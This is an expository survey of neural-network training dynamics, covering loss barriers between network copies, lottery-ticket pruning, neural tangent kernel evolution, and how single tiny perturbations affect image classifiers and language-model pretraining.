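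Distances in weight space show a similar pattern for the CIFAR-10 networks. When the networks become stable, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 are closer to their starting weights than to their final ones, whereas the two ImageNet networks are already closer to their final weights.

The copies also end up far apart. Frankle and colleagues compared the distance between two finished copies with the distance a network travels from its starting weights over a whole run. For networks copied at the point of stability, the distance between copies was more than half of the distance travelled for ResNet-20 and VGG-16, about half for Inception-v3 and about a quarter for ResNet-50. Every mixture of the two copies' weights still has nearly the same test error as the copies themselves, so a basin can be wide compared with the distance a network travels in training.

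Two copies could in principle separate early and later return to the same basin. To check, Frankle and colleagues mixed the two copies' weights at every epoch, not only at the end. When the copies separated at step 0, a barrier appeared quickly and grew as training went on. Part of that growth occurs because no mixture does much worse than guessing, so the barrier can only become large once the copies are accurate. When ResNet-20 copies separated at step 2,000, there was no barrier at any epoch. The exception was a heavily pruned VGG-16 copied at step 1,000, where a barrier rose early in training and then fell back to zero.

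### Pruned networks and lottery tickets

Pruning means deleting some of a network's weights, usually after training, to make it smaller. Often 90% of the weights can be deleted with no loss of accuracy after a little more training. Training a network that is this sparse from the beginning usually works worse. Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019 that a randomly initialised network still contains a small subnetwork that could reach full accuracy if trained by itself. They called this the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, because such a subnetwork was lucky in its starting weights.

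They find these subnetworks with iterative magnitude pruning, which trains the network to the end, deletes the 20% of weights closest to zero, resets the remaining weights to their starting values, and repeats the cycle until few enough are left. The procedure worked on small tasks but failed on larger ones, and nobody had a good explanation for the difference.

Instability analysis supplied a candidate. Frankle and colleagues made two copies of each pruned network at its starting weights, trained them with different SGD noise and measured the barrier. (For the ImageNet networks they pruned once instead of in cycles, to save compute.)

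| Network | Weights kept | Accuracy, full network | Accuracy, pruned network | Stable from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 3.5% | 98.3% | 98.2% | yes |
| ResNet-20, low learning rate | 8.6% | 88.8% | 89.0% | yes |
| VGG-16, low learning rate | 5.5% | 91.7% | 91.6% | yes |
| ResNet-20 | 16.8% | 91.7% | 88.5% | no |
| VGG-16 | 1.5% | 93.7% | 90.9% | no |
| ResNet-50 | 30% | 76.1% | 73.7% | no |
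| Inception-v3 | 30% | 78.1% | 75.7% | no |

The pruned networks reached full accuracy only where they were stable. Versions of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 trained with a learning rate warm-up were also stable and reached full accuracy. The unstable pruned networks did about as well as networks with the same connections and freshly drawn starting weights, so keeping the original starting weights gave no clear advantage.

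Since full networks become stable after some training, Frankle and colleagues tried resetting the pruned networks' weights to their values at a later step k. The pruned ResNet-20 became stable when reset to step 500, VGG-16 to step 1,000, ResNet-50 to epoch 5 and Inception-v3 to epoch 6. All four matched the full network's accuracy when reset to about the same points. The pruned ImageNet networks became stable far sooner than the full ones, which took until epochs 18 and 28.

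The full ResNet-20 reaches 91.7% accuracy although it is unstable at the start, so instability does not in general make a network worse. It reduces accuracy only in the sparse networks. ResNet-20 networks with between 13.4% and 51.2% of their weights remaining became stable and matched the full network's accuracy at about the same step. In sparser networks, error still fell once they became stable, but never to the level of the full network. Stability therefore looks necessary for a very sparse network to match the full network's accuracy, but it is not sufficient.

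These results are correlations across reset points and networks. Maene, Li and Moens (2021) strengthened them with an intervention in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*. Using a training method that is stable in this sense, they could reset large pruned networks all the way to initialisation. They concluded that a ticket retrains to the region the full network had already found, and that the ticket cannot be found without training the full network first. If so, the ticket depends less on luck than on where the earlier training went.

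Differences between basins may also explain why a pruning pattern from one run fails with new starting weights. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025), Adnan, Jain and colleagues argue that the pattern doesn't match the basin the new run is heading for. Rearranging the pattern to fit the new basin significantly improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

### What a small barrier leaves open

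A threshold of 2 percentage points on the error rate is lenient for an accurate network. ResNet-50 misclassifies 24% of test images, so a 2-point rise increases its mistakes by about a twelfth. LeNet misclassifies 1.7%, so the same rise would more than double its mistakes without counting as a barrier. LeNet's actual rise was under one point, but that could still mean 50% more mistakes.

Measuring error can reveal barriers that look small in loss, though. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf trained copies of a network on different parts of the data in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025). In some cases the loss barrier was only between 0.1 and 1, while accuracy along the line dropped by up to 15%. They also warn that overfitting can make test loss look flat along the line.

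Neither version of the barrier measures whether two networks make the same predictions. For example, a linear classifier with two weights labels an input (x₁, x₂) positive if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero. Suppose one such classifier has weights (1, 0), another has weights (0, 1), and the test inputs (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) should both be labeled positive. The first classifier gets only the first input right and the second gets only the second right, so they disagree on both. The midpoint between them, with weights (0.5, 0.5), gets both inputs right, and no mixture of the two does worse than the original classifiers, so the barrier is zero despite their disagreement.

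Frankle and colleagues checked how far this happens in practice by comparing the copies of their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in four other ways. They measured the straight-line distance and the angle between the final weights, the number of images the copies labeled differently, and the distance between the copies' lists of losses on individual images.

For the full networks, none of these measures changed noticeably at the step where the barrier disappeared. The distance between the weights shrank steadily as k grew, in proportion to the logarithm of k. The number of images the copies labelled differently stayed about the same for nearly all values of k, and declined gradually only at the latest steps for two variants of ResNet-20. Frankle and colleagues saw no relationship between this number and instability. By this measure, moving the copies into one basin did not by itself make their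 answers more alike.

In the pruned networks, the barrier and the predictions did change together. Two copies of the pruned ResNet-20 gave different labels to about 1,100 of the 10,000 test images when reset to step 0, and to about 350 when reset to step 1,000, where they are stable. Some of that drop comes from better accuracy, as the error rate fell from 11% to 8.5%, but the ratio of their disagreement to the amount expected from independent errors also fell, from 0.53 to 0.22.

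Later comparisons also find a loose connection between sharing a basin and making similar predictions. Hepburn and colleagues found that models from the same basin make the same mistakes more often than models from different basins. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, copied small MNIST networks partway through training and examined the outputs along the line between the finished copies. For most pairs the loss stayed low, but the outputs on test images still varied visibly while loss and error were stable.

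In 2015 Goodfellow and colleagues found that the loss falls smoothly along the straight line from a network's starting weights to its final ones, and concluded that the tasks were fairly easy to optimise. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, varied the data, the starting weights and the optimiser and found that the shape of the loss along this line did not predict test accuracy. For example, training on less data lowered or removed the barriers along the line but made the network worse. Instability analysis uses the line between two trained copies instead, so this finding does not undermine it. The finding is still a reason to conclude from a flat line only that the networks along it perform about equally well.

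The count of differently labelled images also conflicts with a later measurement. In their October 2020 experiments, Fort and colleagues found that the predictions of two copies became more alike the later the copies separated, even when they separated late enough that there was no barrier between them.

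## Parent and child networks: the moment of separation and the distance between predictions

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues made this measurement for a paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, using the copying procedure from Frankle and colleagues. A *parent* network trains until the spawn time. Several *children* then start from the parent's weights, and each trains to the end with its own random batches. Besides the barrier between finished children, Fort and colleagues measured how much the children's predictions differ and how the parent's response to its training examples changes as it learns.

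Most of the experiments use a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs in 100 classes. The learning rate starts at 0.1. Training on CIFAR-10 lasts 160 epochs, and the rate falls tenfold after epoch 80 and again after epoch 120. Training on CIFAR-100 lasts 200 epochs, with cuts after epochs 60, 120 and 160.

These cuts to the learning rate could alone make children that separate late end up alike, because a lower rate means smaller steps. Fort and colleagues therefore also trained parents and children at a constant rate for 200 epochs, long enough for the distance between children to level off. In an appendix, they repeated the main measurements on a wider residual network, a six-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-20 without batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, and found a similar pattern. All of these networks classify images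 from two closely related datasets, a limitation that one reviewer raised in the paper's public reviews.

### The barrier between children

For the ResNet-20 on both datasets, the error barrier between two fully trained children drops to about zero once the spawn time reaches two to three epochs. Frankle and colleagues had reported 2,000 steps, or about five epochs, for the same network on CIFAR-10. This difference means little, because Fort and colleagues estimated the moment from a falling curve instead of using a fixed cut-off like the 2-point threshold. Elsewhere they give two to five epochs, about one epoch, and about ten epochs for all networks. Their table of training settings also lists no batch size, so readers can't convert these epochs into steps. Their safest statement is the broadest one, that the final basin is settled between 1% and 10% of the way through training.

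Fort and colleagues also mapped the test error on the plane in weight space that passes through two children and their parent at the spawn time. Two children from an early spawn time lie in separate low-error areas, and their predictions are far apart. Two children from a later spawn time lie in the same low-error area.

A barrier is an average over many images, and its height can differ widely between them. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) gives each training image a difficulty score, the size of the error in the network's predicted probabilities early in training, averaged over ten runs. It then measures the barrier between children separately on the 1,000 easiest images, the 1,000 hardest and 1,000 random ones. On the easy images the barrier vanishes at very early spawn times, while on the hard images it stays high until much later spawn times. Two children can therefore share a basin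 on most of the data while a barrier still separates them on the hard images, where we would also expect trained networks to disagree.

### The distance between predictions

Fort and colleagues measured the distance between two networks' predictions as their normalised disagreement on the test set, where 0 means identical labels and 1 means uncorrelated errors. They plotted this distance between fully trained children against the spawn epoch, and included the distance between two parents trained independently from the start as a reference.

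The distance between two children's predictions falls as the spawn time increases, and it continues to fall after the barrier has reached zero. Two children in the same basin still disagree on some images, though less than two networks in different basins do. In a two-dimensional map of the predictions of three parents and three pairs of children, siblings that separate later stay closer to each other and to their parent.

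The graph shows the earliest children and the independent parents on one scale, but the text gives no figure for the gap between them. Some gap would not be surprising, because children that separate at the first step still share their starting weights, while independent parents do not. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan varied starting weights and data order separately in an appendix to their ensemble paper, and found that both make predictions more diverse, with starting weights having the larger effect. So two networks may have a barrier between them as high as random guessing and still resemble each other slightly more than two independent networks do.

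One reviewer proposed a simpler explanation for the whole trend. Gradients shrink as the loss falls, and a late child has fewer epochs left, so perhaps it doesn't travel far from its parent. The constant-rate experiment rules out the learning rate cuts as the cause, and also lack of time, since the distances had levelled off by the end. It does not rule out smaller gradients, which shrink the steps even at a constant rate, so part of the trend may reflect only that late children take smaller steps.

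The distance may not keep falling with later separation once the barrier has gone. Frankle and colleagues had already counted the images that two copies label differently, and for full networks that count barely changed with the moment of separation. The two groups may have covered different ranges of separation times, and some of their training settings differ. Normalisation probably doesn't explain the discrepancy, since finished children should have similar accuracy whatever their spawn time.

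Fort and colleagues also describe their constant-rate results in two ways. In one passage, the distances between children drop at an early spawn time and then stay constant, and in another they keep shrinking. The error bars don't settle which is right, because they show how much the distance fluctuated over the last 25 epochs of training, not how much it varies between repeated experiments. In both descriptions, the children spawned earliest differ the most.

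Experiments on language models support the same conclusion. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) trained models on web text and let ensemble members branch off after 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% or 62.5% of the training budget. Predictions varied substantially less among members that branched late than among members trained independently.

### The neural tangent kernel

The other half of the paper is about a quantity that measures how learning on one example affects a network's output on another. For a network with a single output f(x), let ∇f(x) be the gradient of that output with respect to all the weights. If the weights change by a small amount Δw, the output on x changes by about ∇f(x)·Δw.

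Now take one step of gradient descent on a training example x′. The step moves the weights by −η ℓ′ ∇f(x′), where η is the learning rate and ℓ′ is the slope of the loss on x′ with respect to the network's output. Putting the two together,

change in f(x) ≈ −η ℓ′ κ(x, x′), where κ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

The function κ is the *neural tangent kernel*, or NTK. A kernel takes two inputs and returns a number for how closely they are related. The NTK is large if a training step that corrects the output on x′ also moves the output on x, and zero if learning on one input has no effect on the other.

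A network with three weights shows how the kernel can change. Let the input have two parts, x₁ and x₂, and let f(x) = u(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂). Working out the gradient gives

κ(x, x′) = (v·x)(v·x′) + u²(x·x′)

Suppose u = 1 and v = (1, 0), with inputs a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). Then κ(a, b) = 0, so a training step on a does not change the output on b. If training later brings v to (1, 1), κ(a, b) becomes 1, and a step on a also changes the output on b.

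To compare two kernels, Fort and colleagues write the values for all pairs of examples in a table, K, and take one minus the cosine of the angle between the two tables:

kernel distance = 1 − (K·K′)/(|K||K′|)

Here K·K′ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Doubling every entry of a table leaves the distance unchanged, so the distance measures changes in the pattern of relations, not in overall size. In the example, the table for a and b starts with the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) and ends with the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so the distance between the two tables is 0.15.

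The kernel matters because of what happens when it stays fixed. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that if a network is extremely wide and the learning rate very small, the kernel keeps the value it had at the random start. The network then behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights w₀,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

which is much easier to analyse than a real network. Researchers call this the *lazy regime*. Whether networks of ordinary size ever enter it depends on how much their kernels change, and when.

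### The kernel while the basin is undecided

Fort and colleagues tracked the kernel's speed, which they define as the distance between two kernels 0.4 epochs apart, divided by that time. For the ResNet-20, the speed starts high and falls together with the barrier between children. Once the barrier has gone, the speed settles at a low value above zero. The same happens in the runs with a constant learning rate, so learning rate cuts do not cause the slowdown. The set of neurons that each input activates also changes quickly at first and slowly later.

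They then tested how useful the kernel is at each stage, in two steps:

1. Train the network normally for some number of epochs.
2. Replace it with its linear approximation around the weights it has reached, and train only that approximation for another 200 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001.

Starting the second step at epoch 0 corresponds to the fixed random kernel of the theory. Starting it after three or four epochs cut the error by at least a factor of 3, and starting it between epochs 30 and 90 gave about the same error as 200 epochs of ordinary training. By this test, much of the useful change in the kernel happens in the first few epochs, before the network's final basin is settled, and the rest comes more slowly.

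The match with full training should be discounted somewhat. For each starting epoch, Fort and colleagues kept the linear model from the point where its test error was lowest, which favors it. The parent in this experiment trained at a constant learning rate of 0.1, and from their description the 200-epoch reference seems to have done the same. A network normally gains accuracy when the learning rate drops, so some of the linear model's success may come from its much lower rate.

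The linear model also starts with an advantage, because the first term of the approximation contains the predictions the real network had already reached. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, drop that term when they test a kernel. They note that with the term included, a linear model around the final weights would trivially match the trained network.

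The reviews show that the submitted draft made a stronger claim, that the learned kernel outperformed full training after about a tenth of the training time. But the draft compared the kernel with a network at epoch 100 of a 200-epoch run. Reviewers objected, and the published version reports that the kernel matches full training after 15% to 45% of the training time.

To control for the learning rate, Fort and colleagues also took children from the same epochs and continued training them as ordinary networks, at the same rate of 0.001 but for 1,000 epochs. When the parent had trained for only a few epochs, these children ended with clearly lower error than the linear models. For later starting points the advantage disappeared, at about the same spawn time as the barrier between children. So a linear approximation misses something that helps the network early in training, even at a tiny learning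 rate.

The wider residual network fits this pattern less well. Its linear approximation improved with training, but when Fort and colleagues put the resulting weights back into the original network, the accuracy did not improve.

### Whether the kernel has two phases

Fort and colleagues describe a short chaotic period followed by a long stable one. One reviewer asked whether they meant "chaotic" in the technical sense, in which small differences grow exponentially. Parent-and-child experiments can't establish such growth, because the children receive fresh noise at every step instead of a single small disturbance.

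Vyas and colleagues dispute that the boundary is sharp for the kernel. They took the kernel from a convolutional network at many points in training, fitted each one to the whole training set, and measured its test error at telling dogs from horses in synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. On a log-log plot against time, the error was nearly constant for the first half epoch, then fell along a roughly straight line until epoch 32, when their measurements ended.

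The choice of axes affects whether the kernel appears to change in two phases. Suppose a kernel's error halves every time the training time quadruples. It goes from 40% at epoch 1 to 20% at epoch 4, 10% at epoch 16 and 5% at epoch 64. On linear axes this looks like a plunge followed by a plateau, although the error follows the same rule throughout. Vyas and colleagues regard their results as compatible with those of Fort and colleagues but object to the idea of a phase transition. Their argument weakens the case for two phases of the kernel, but it doesn't apply to the barrier, which they did not measure.

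*On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines what the kernel does after it slows down. The paper measures how far the kernel moved from its state at steps 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. Each distance rose and then levelled off, as if the kernel were wandering inside a narrow cone. In a second experiment, training switched from ordinary to linear at different steps and always stopped at step 10,000. Later switches gave better test performance, especially after step 2,000, so ordinary training still benefits from the kernel's movement in the stable period. Fort and colleagues similarly found that linear training catches up with the full run only when it starts after 30 or more epochs.

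Zhou and colleagues place the end of the fast period at about step 2,000 in that paper, but between steps 100 and 500 for a ResNet-20 in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025). The boundary varies so much between experiments that it is hard to treat as a single event. Zhou and colleagues also show a counterexample in which the kernel keeps evolving throughout training, with no clear division into phases.

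The evidence for transformers, the network type behind most current language models, is more limited. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) follows the kernel of a vision transformer over 800 epochs and finds that it comes close to a fixed reference kernel within the first 50 epochs. The measurement covers only ten training examples.

### Correlation and cause

The barrier, the kernel's speed and the advantage of ordinary over linear training all fall together, and Fort and colleagues plot them against each other to show how closely. The points in these plots are successive epochs of training. Almost everything about a network, including its loss and gradients, changes fast in the first few epochs, so any two quantities that fall in that period will be correlated. These experiments don't show that the basin becomes settled because the kernel slows down, since that would require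 changing the kernel's speed while leaving the rest of training alone. Both could have a common cause. As the loss falls, the gradients shrink and the weights move less, which would slow the kernel and also keep two children close together.

If the kernel froze completely at the spawn time, two children with equal loss could not have a loss barrier between them. The usual classification loss is convex in the network's outputs, so the loss at a mixture of two outputs is never higher than the same mixture of their losses. In a linear approximation, a mixture of weights gives the same mixture of outputs, so this also holds for mixtures of weights. The converse does not hold, because real kernels keep moving after the barrier has gone. The argument also does not limit how far they can move before a barrier appears.

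*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* shows that at any given epoch, the kernel changes faster on difficult images than on easy ones. The barrier between children also lasts longest on the difficult images. Since this compares images at the same epoch, training time can't explain the match, but difficulty itself could produce both effects. When a tenth of the labels are random, the kernel's speed drops sharply for the very hardest images, perhaps because the network can't fit them at all.

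### Which paper showed what

The claim that ensembles work well because their members separate early in training combines results from three papers:

| Paper | What the experiment varies | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Frankle and colleagues | The step at which two copies separate | Error barrier, and also weights and predictions |
| Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues | The spawn time | Barrier, normalised disagreement and kernel |
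| Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan | Independent runs or samples around one solution | Diversity of predictions and accuracy of ensembles |

Frankle and colleagues tied early stability to linear mode connectivity. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues added a measurement of how the distance between predictions varies with spawn time, using independent parents for comparison. The earlier paper had already counted the images that networks labelled differently, but of the three groups, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues were the first to find that predictions depend on spawn time in full networks.

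Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan made the link to ensembles, but they never varied the moment of separation. Their paper came out in December 2019, the same month as the first version of Frankle and colleagues' paper, which it does not cite.

None of the three studies measured how an ensemble's accuracy depends on spawn time. They support each step of an argument: early separation leads to different basins, networks in different basins differ more in their predictions, and averaging more varied predictions helps. The evidence for the last step comes from networks that were independent from the beginning.

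*Learning Neural Network Subspaces* (2021) comes closer to a direct test. It repeats the copying experiment and, for each number of shared epochs, reports the accuracy of the two networks' averaged predictions and that of a single network with their averaged weights. The weight-averaged network matched the accuracy of a normally trained network after very few shared epochs and exceeded it after a moderate number.

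## How small a change is enough: one perturbation in otherwise identical training

When two copies of a network train on different data orders, new differences enter at every step. If the copies end in different basins, the network may have been so sensitive at the moment of copying that any difference would have separated them. Or the separation may have taken thousands of differences, each too weak to matter alone. Experiments with SGD noise cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

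Devin Kwok, Gül Sena Altıntaş, Colin Raffel and David Rolnick tested how far a single difference goes in *The Butterfly Effect*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They changed one copy once, by a tiny amount, and kept everything else the same. (The preprint lists Kwok first and the proceedings list Altıntaş first, so people cite the paper under either name.)

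### One nudge, then identical training

1. Train a network to step t.
2. Copy it, and add a small change to the weights of one copy.
3. Train both copies to the end on the same batches, with the same random alterations of the images and with deterministic computation.
4. Measure the loss barrier between the finished copies, at 11 evenly spaced mixtures of their weights.

Kwok and colleagues checked that the two copies finish exactly identical if step 2 adds nothing. Any difference at the end therefore comes from the perturbation and how training changed it.

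This design also lets the experimenter make the perturbation much smaller or larger than SGD noise, whose size depends on the batch and the learning rate. Kwok and colleagues express the perturbation's size, σ, relative to the network's starting weights, so σ = 0.01 moves the weights by about 1% of their initial size.

Different noise at every step should separate two copies at least as much as one nudge does, so the barrier from a nudge should be a lower bound on the instability of ordinary training. This isn't guaranteed, because later noise could also push the copies back together. To check, Kwok and colleagues repeated Frankle and colleagues' experiment alongside their own, using a nudge about as large as the difference made by one independent training step. The nudge gave lower barriers, as expected.

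### Results for ResNet-20

The main experiments use a ResNet-20 with about a million weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, or 64 epochs. The learning rate rises during the first 2% of training, a phase called *warm-up*, and then falls steadily. The finished networks reach about 89% accuracy.

Nudging the weights by 0.01% of the initial scale at the first step was enough to produce a large barrier. Kwok and colleagues then applied a nudge of this scale to fewer and fewer weights, and changing a single weight still produced a barrier. That change is well below the noise from hardware rounding. Summers and Dinneen had already shown in 2021 that changing one bit of one weight makes runs differ, but the newer experiments show how this extreme sensitivity depends on the time and size of the nudge.

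The sensitivity fades quickly. The same nudges had far less effect at step 125, only 0.5% of the way through training. At that point the network has seen only a third of the training images and the learning rate is still rising. After half of training, only nudges of 10% of the initial scale produced a barrier.

In the experiments with nudges, stability appears to develop gradually. The largest nudge that a network can absorb keeps growing throughout training, and the network becomes stable to SGD noise once that limit exceeds the size of the noise. Frankle and colleagues found that their ResNet-20 became stable to SGD noise at about step 2,000. The stronger the disturbance, the later the same network would become stable to it.

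Zhou and colleagues used the same design with a nudge of size 10⁻⁷. Their ResNet-20 became stable between steps 100 and 500, at about the time its kernel began to change more slowly. This agrees well with the drop that Kwok and colleagues saw by step 125. For a VGG-16, a nudge caused a substantial barrier and high disagreement only if it came before about step 2,500. This is surprisingly late, since Frankle and colleagues found VGG-16 stable to the stronger disturbance of SGD noise from step 1,000. The difference may be partly due to the measures, since Zhou and colleagues looked at test loss, while Frankle and colleagues applied their 2-point threshold to test error.

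### Nudges along the gradient and in random directions

Kwok and colleagues perturbed the weights in two ways. A *batch perturbation* takes the gradient of the loss on a randomly drawn batch and rescales it to the chosen size, so it moves the weights in a direction that training might have taken. A *Gaussian perturbation* draws a random number for each weight from the same kind of bell curve used to set the starting weights, so it favours no direction.

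At the start of training, both kinds of perturbation produced high barriers. Their direction hardly matters at that stage, so the instability comes mainly from the state of the network. Later, direction matters more, and networks are more stable to Gaussian perturbations than to batch perturbations of the same size. This is probably because a random direction in a million dimensions barely overlaps with the few directions in which the loss curves strongly. Experiments with SGD noise test only the directions in which batch gradients tend to point, so a network that is stable to SGD noise may respond differently to other disturbances.

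Because a barrier does not show that two copies have learned different things, Kwok and colleagues also compared the networks' internal signals. They computed *angular CKA* on the outputs of the last block of layers for 1,000 images. This distance is 0 when two sets of signals have the same structure and π/2 when they are unrelated. Earlier and larger nudges gave larger distances, and copies whose signals differed more made more accurate ensembles. Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other did not lower the barrier, which suggests that the copies had not learned the same function with their neurons in a different order.

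None of these measures counts the test images that two copies label differently, so the results do not translate directly into normalised disagreement.

### Settings that change the stability

Kwok and colleagues then varied the training recipe, one change at a time:

| Change to the standard recipe | Effect on stability | Also different |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up over 20% of training instead of 2% | higher | |
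| Batches of 512 images instead of 128 | higher | 10,000 steps instead of 25,000 |
| ResNet-8, shallower and wider, with a similar number of weights | highest | |
| Adam instead of SGD | lower | learning rate 0.003 instead of 0.1; 20,000 steps |
| Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step | lower | 20,000 steps |

(Adam is an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.)

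*The Butterfly Effect* is inconsistent on two of these rows. The main text gives the effects in the table, but an appendix reports that larger batches raised the barriers and that weight decay made training slightly more stable, particularly right after initialisation. Its conference slides agree with the main text. The safest results are those for warm-up and for the wider, shallower network, where the paper is consistent and the number of training steps did not change.

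Kwok and colleagues suggest that the wide network is stable because it is closer to the lazy regime. That could explain the stability, since a frozen kernel rules out a loss barrier between copies with equal loss, but they did not measure the kernel.

Combining the wide network with the long warm-up improved stability more than either change alone, but a perturbation at the first step still produced a barrier. No setting tested removed the instability at the start of training.

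A lower learning rate can remove this sensitivity to small changes. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, trained about 500,000 networks, including image classifiers and BERT language models. At low learning rates, pairs of networks with almost identical starting weights ended up alike, but they also trained less well. This trade-off appeared in most of the settings they tried, and the best-performing learning rate was often one at which outcomes were irreproducible.

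### Whether training is chaotic

The phrase "butterfly effect" comes from chaos theory. In a chaotic system, a small difference d between two starting points grows exponentially,

d(t) ≈ d(0) e^(λt)

where λ is the largest *Lyapunov exponent*. If λ is positive, nearby paths separate exponentially. If it is zero, they separate more slowly, and if it is negative, the distance between them stays bounded. The full mathematical definition of chaos has two further conditions, but Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf (2022), in *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*, keep only sensitivity to the starting point, as most of this literature does.

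Gradient descent can amplify differences in this way. Suppose the weights of two copies differ by a small amount in a direction where the loss has curvature h. The gradients of the copies then differ by h times that amount, so one step with learning rate η multiplies the difference by

1 − ηh

The difference grows if h is negative, as on top of a hump, or larger than 2/η, as in a valley so narrow that each step overshoots the bottom and lands higher on the other side.

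The loss (w² − 1)²/4 from the toy example shows both cases. At w = 0 its curvature is −1, which gives the growth factor of 1.5 at η = 0.5. At w = 1 the curvature is 2 and the factor at the same η is 0, so a small push vanishes almost at once. If η is above 1, the factor at w = 1 is below −1, and the weight no longer settles at that minimum. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, studied the same curve and found that a large enough learning rate makes the weight jump around chaotically.

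Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between the weights of a network and its nudged copy did not grow exponentially over training, and neither did the barrier. The curves for nudges of different sizes were almost indistinguishable. If the network had followed the exponential formula, the distance would have formed a straight line on a logarithmic plot, and a nudge ten times smaller would have kept the distance ten times smaller until the growth levelled off.

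This is good evidence against exponential growth over the whole run, but it doesn't rule out a short burst at the start. A difference that grows by a factor of 1.5 per step needs about 23 steps to become 10,000 times larger, and starting from a nudge ten times smaller adds only about six steps. In a run of 25,000 steps, such a burst would look like a sudden jump, and the curves for all sizes of nudge would coincide.

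Experiments on small networks have found bursts of this kind. Jiménez-González and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, using the whole training set at every step so there was no SGD noise. They changed each starting weight by at most 10⁻⁸. With a learning rate of 10, the distance between the networks roughly doubled at every step for about 30 steps and then levelled off. Exponential growth appeared at unusually large learning rates, between 1 and 10, and no starting point showed it below that range. Almost every starting point showed it at a rate of about 7.5, where training was fastest.

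Herrmann and colleagues studied small networks trained on images of digits and clothing at more ordinary learning rates. The Lyapunov exponents they computed were positive early in training, then fell towards zero. Perturbed networks kept drifting slowly away from the original even after accuracy stopped improving. The distance between them fitted √(αt² + βt), the formula for a steady drift plus a random walk.

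Herrmann and colleagues also tried to remove the sensitivity to small changes. At each step they deleted the part of the update that lay in directions where differences grow, nearly all of which had negative curvature. The networks then got stuck at much lower accuracy, while deleting the directions of positive curvature did little harm. They conclude that chaos is inherent in SGD. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because the loss can still fall a long way in directions of negative curvature, so deleting them removes progress as well as sensitivity.

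Ly and Gong argue that training is less predictable than chaos alone would make it. In many chaotic systems, more precise knowledge of the starting point still helps to predict where the system will end up. They propose that training has *riddled basins*, in which every starting point that leads to one solution has starting points arbitrarily close to it that lead to another. Extra precision would then never settle the outcome. (A basin here is the set of starting weights that training takes to a given solution, not a region of low loss.)

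Their test measures how the chance of a different outcome depends on the size ε of the nudge:

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

If φ = 1, a nudge half as large changes the outcome half as often. In a toy network with four weights, φ was 0.08, so halving the chance takes a nudge almost 6,000 times smaller. For a VGG-12 on MNIST, φ was zero within the margin of error over ten orders of magnitude. About 48% of pairs reached different outcomes even when the nudge was the smallest change a computer can store. Two networks' predictions differed on about 2.9% of inputs, however small the nudge. Half the labels in the training data were randomised, but Ly and Gong report the same behaviour without label noise.

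They derive the riddled structure from theory in the toy network, but describe the evidence in real networks only as "consistent with" riddling. An ordinary burst of exponential growth would produce the same plateau if it lasted long enough. At a factor of 1.5 per step, a difference grows by ten orders of magnitude in 57 steps. The plateau shows that more precise arithmetic will not make training reproducible, but it is compatible with both explanations.

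Training is therefore chaotic in the loose sense that a tiny early change can alter the result. Researchers have seen the difference between runs grow exponentially mainly in small networks, early in training or at high learning rates, and the ResNet-20 results show that this growth does not continue throughout a run.

### Nudges in language-model pretraining

Language models are much larger and use different optimisers. The first single-perturbation experiments on their *pretraining* (the long initial training on general text) date from 2026. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps. At ten points during training, they slightly changed a copy of the model and continued training both versions on identical batches.

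Within 200 steps of a 10⁻⁵ nudge at step 2,000, the nudged and unnudged models disagreed on the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) in 35.7% of cases, and on 16.2% of multiple-choice benchmark answers. Only 0.8% of the texts they generated were identical. Their loss on held-out text was nearly the same, because most of the changes happened where the model was almost undecided between two tokens. When the same nudge came at step 4,000, the models disagreed on only 1% to 1.5% of tokens after 1,000 further steps, compared with about 27% for the nudge at step 2,000.

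In this model the sensitive period came 40% of the way through training, far later than in the image classifiers. In two repetitions with other random seeds, it came at steps 1,500 and 3,500. The timing seems to depend heavily on the learning rate, which had a correlation of 0.98 with the final separation across the ten points. A nudge at step 4,000 may do little mainly because the updates are small by then. Liu and colleagues did not measure loss barriers, so the models that disagreed may still have been in the same basin.

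For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Perturbing either average separated the copies about as much as perturbing the weights themselves. Two models with identical weights can therefore still diverge if these averages differ, which matters when resuming a run exactly from a saved checkpoint.

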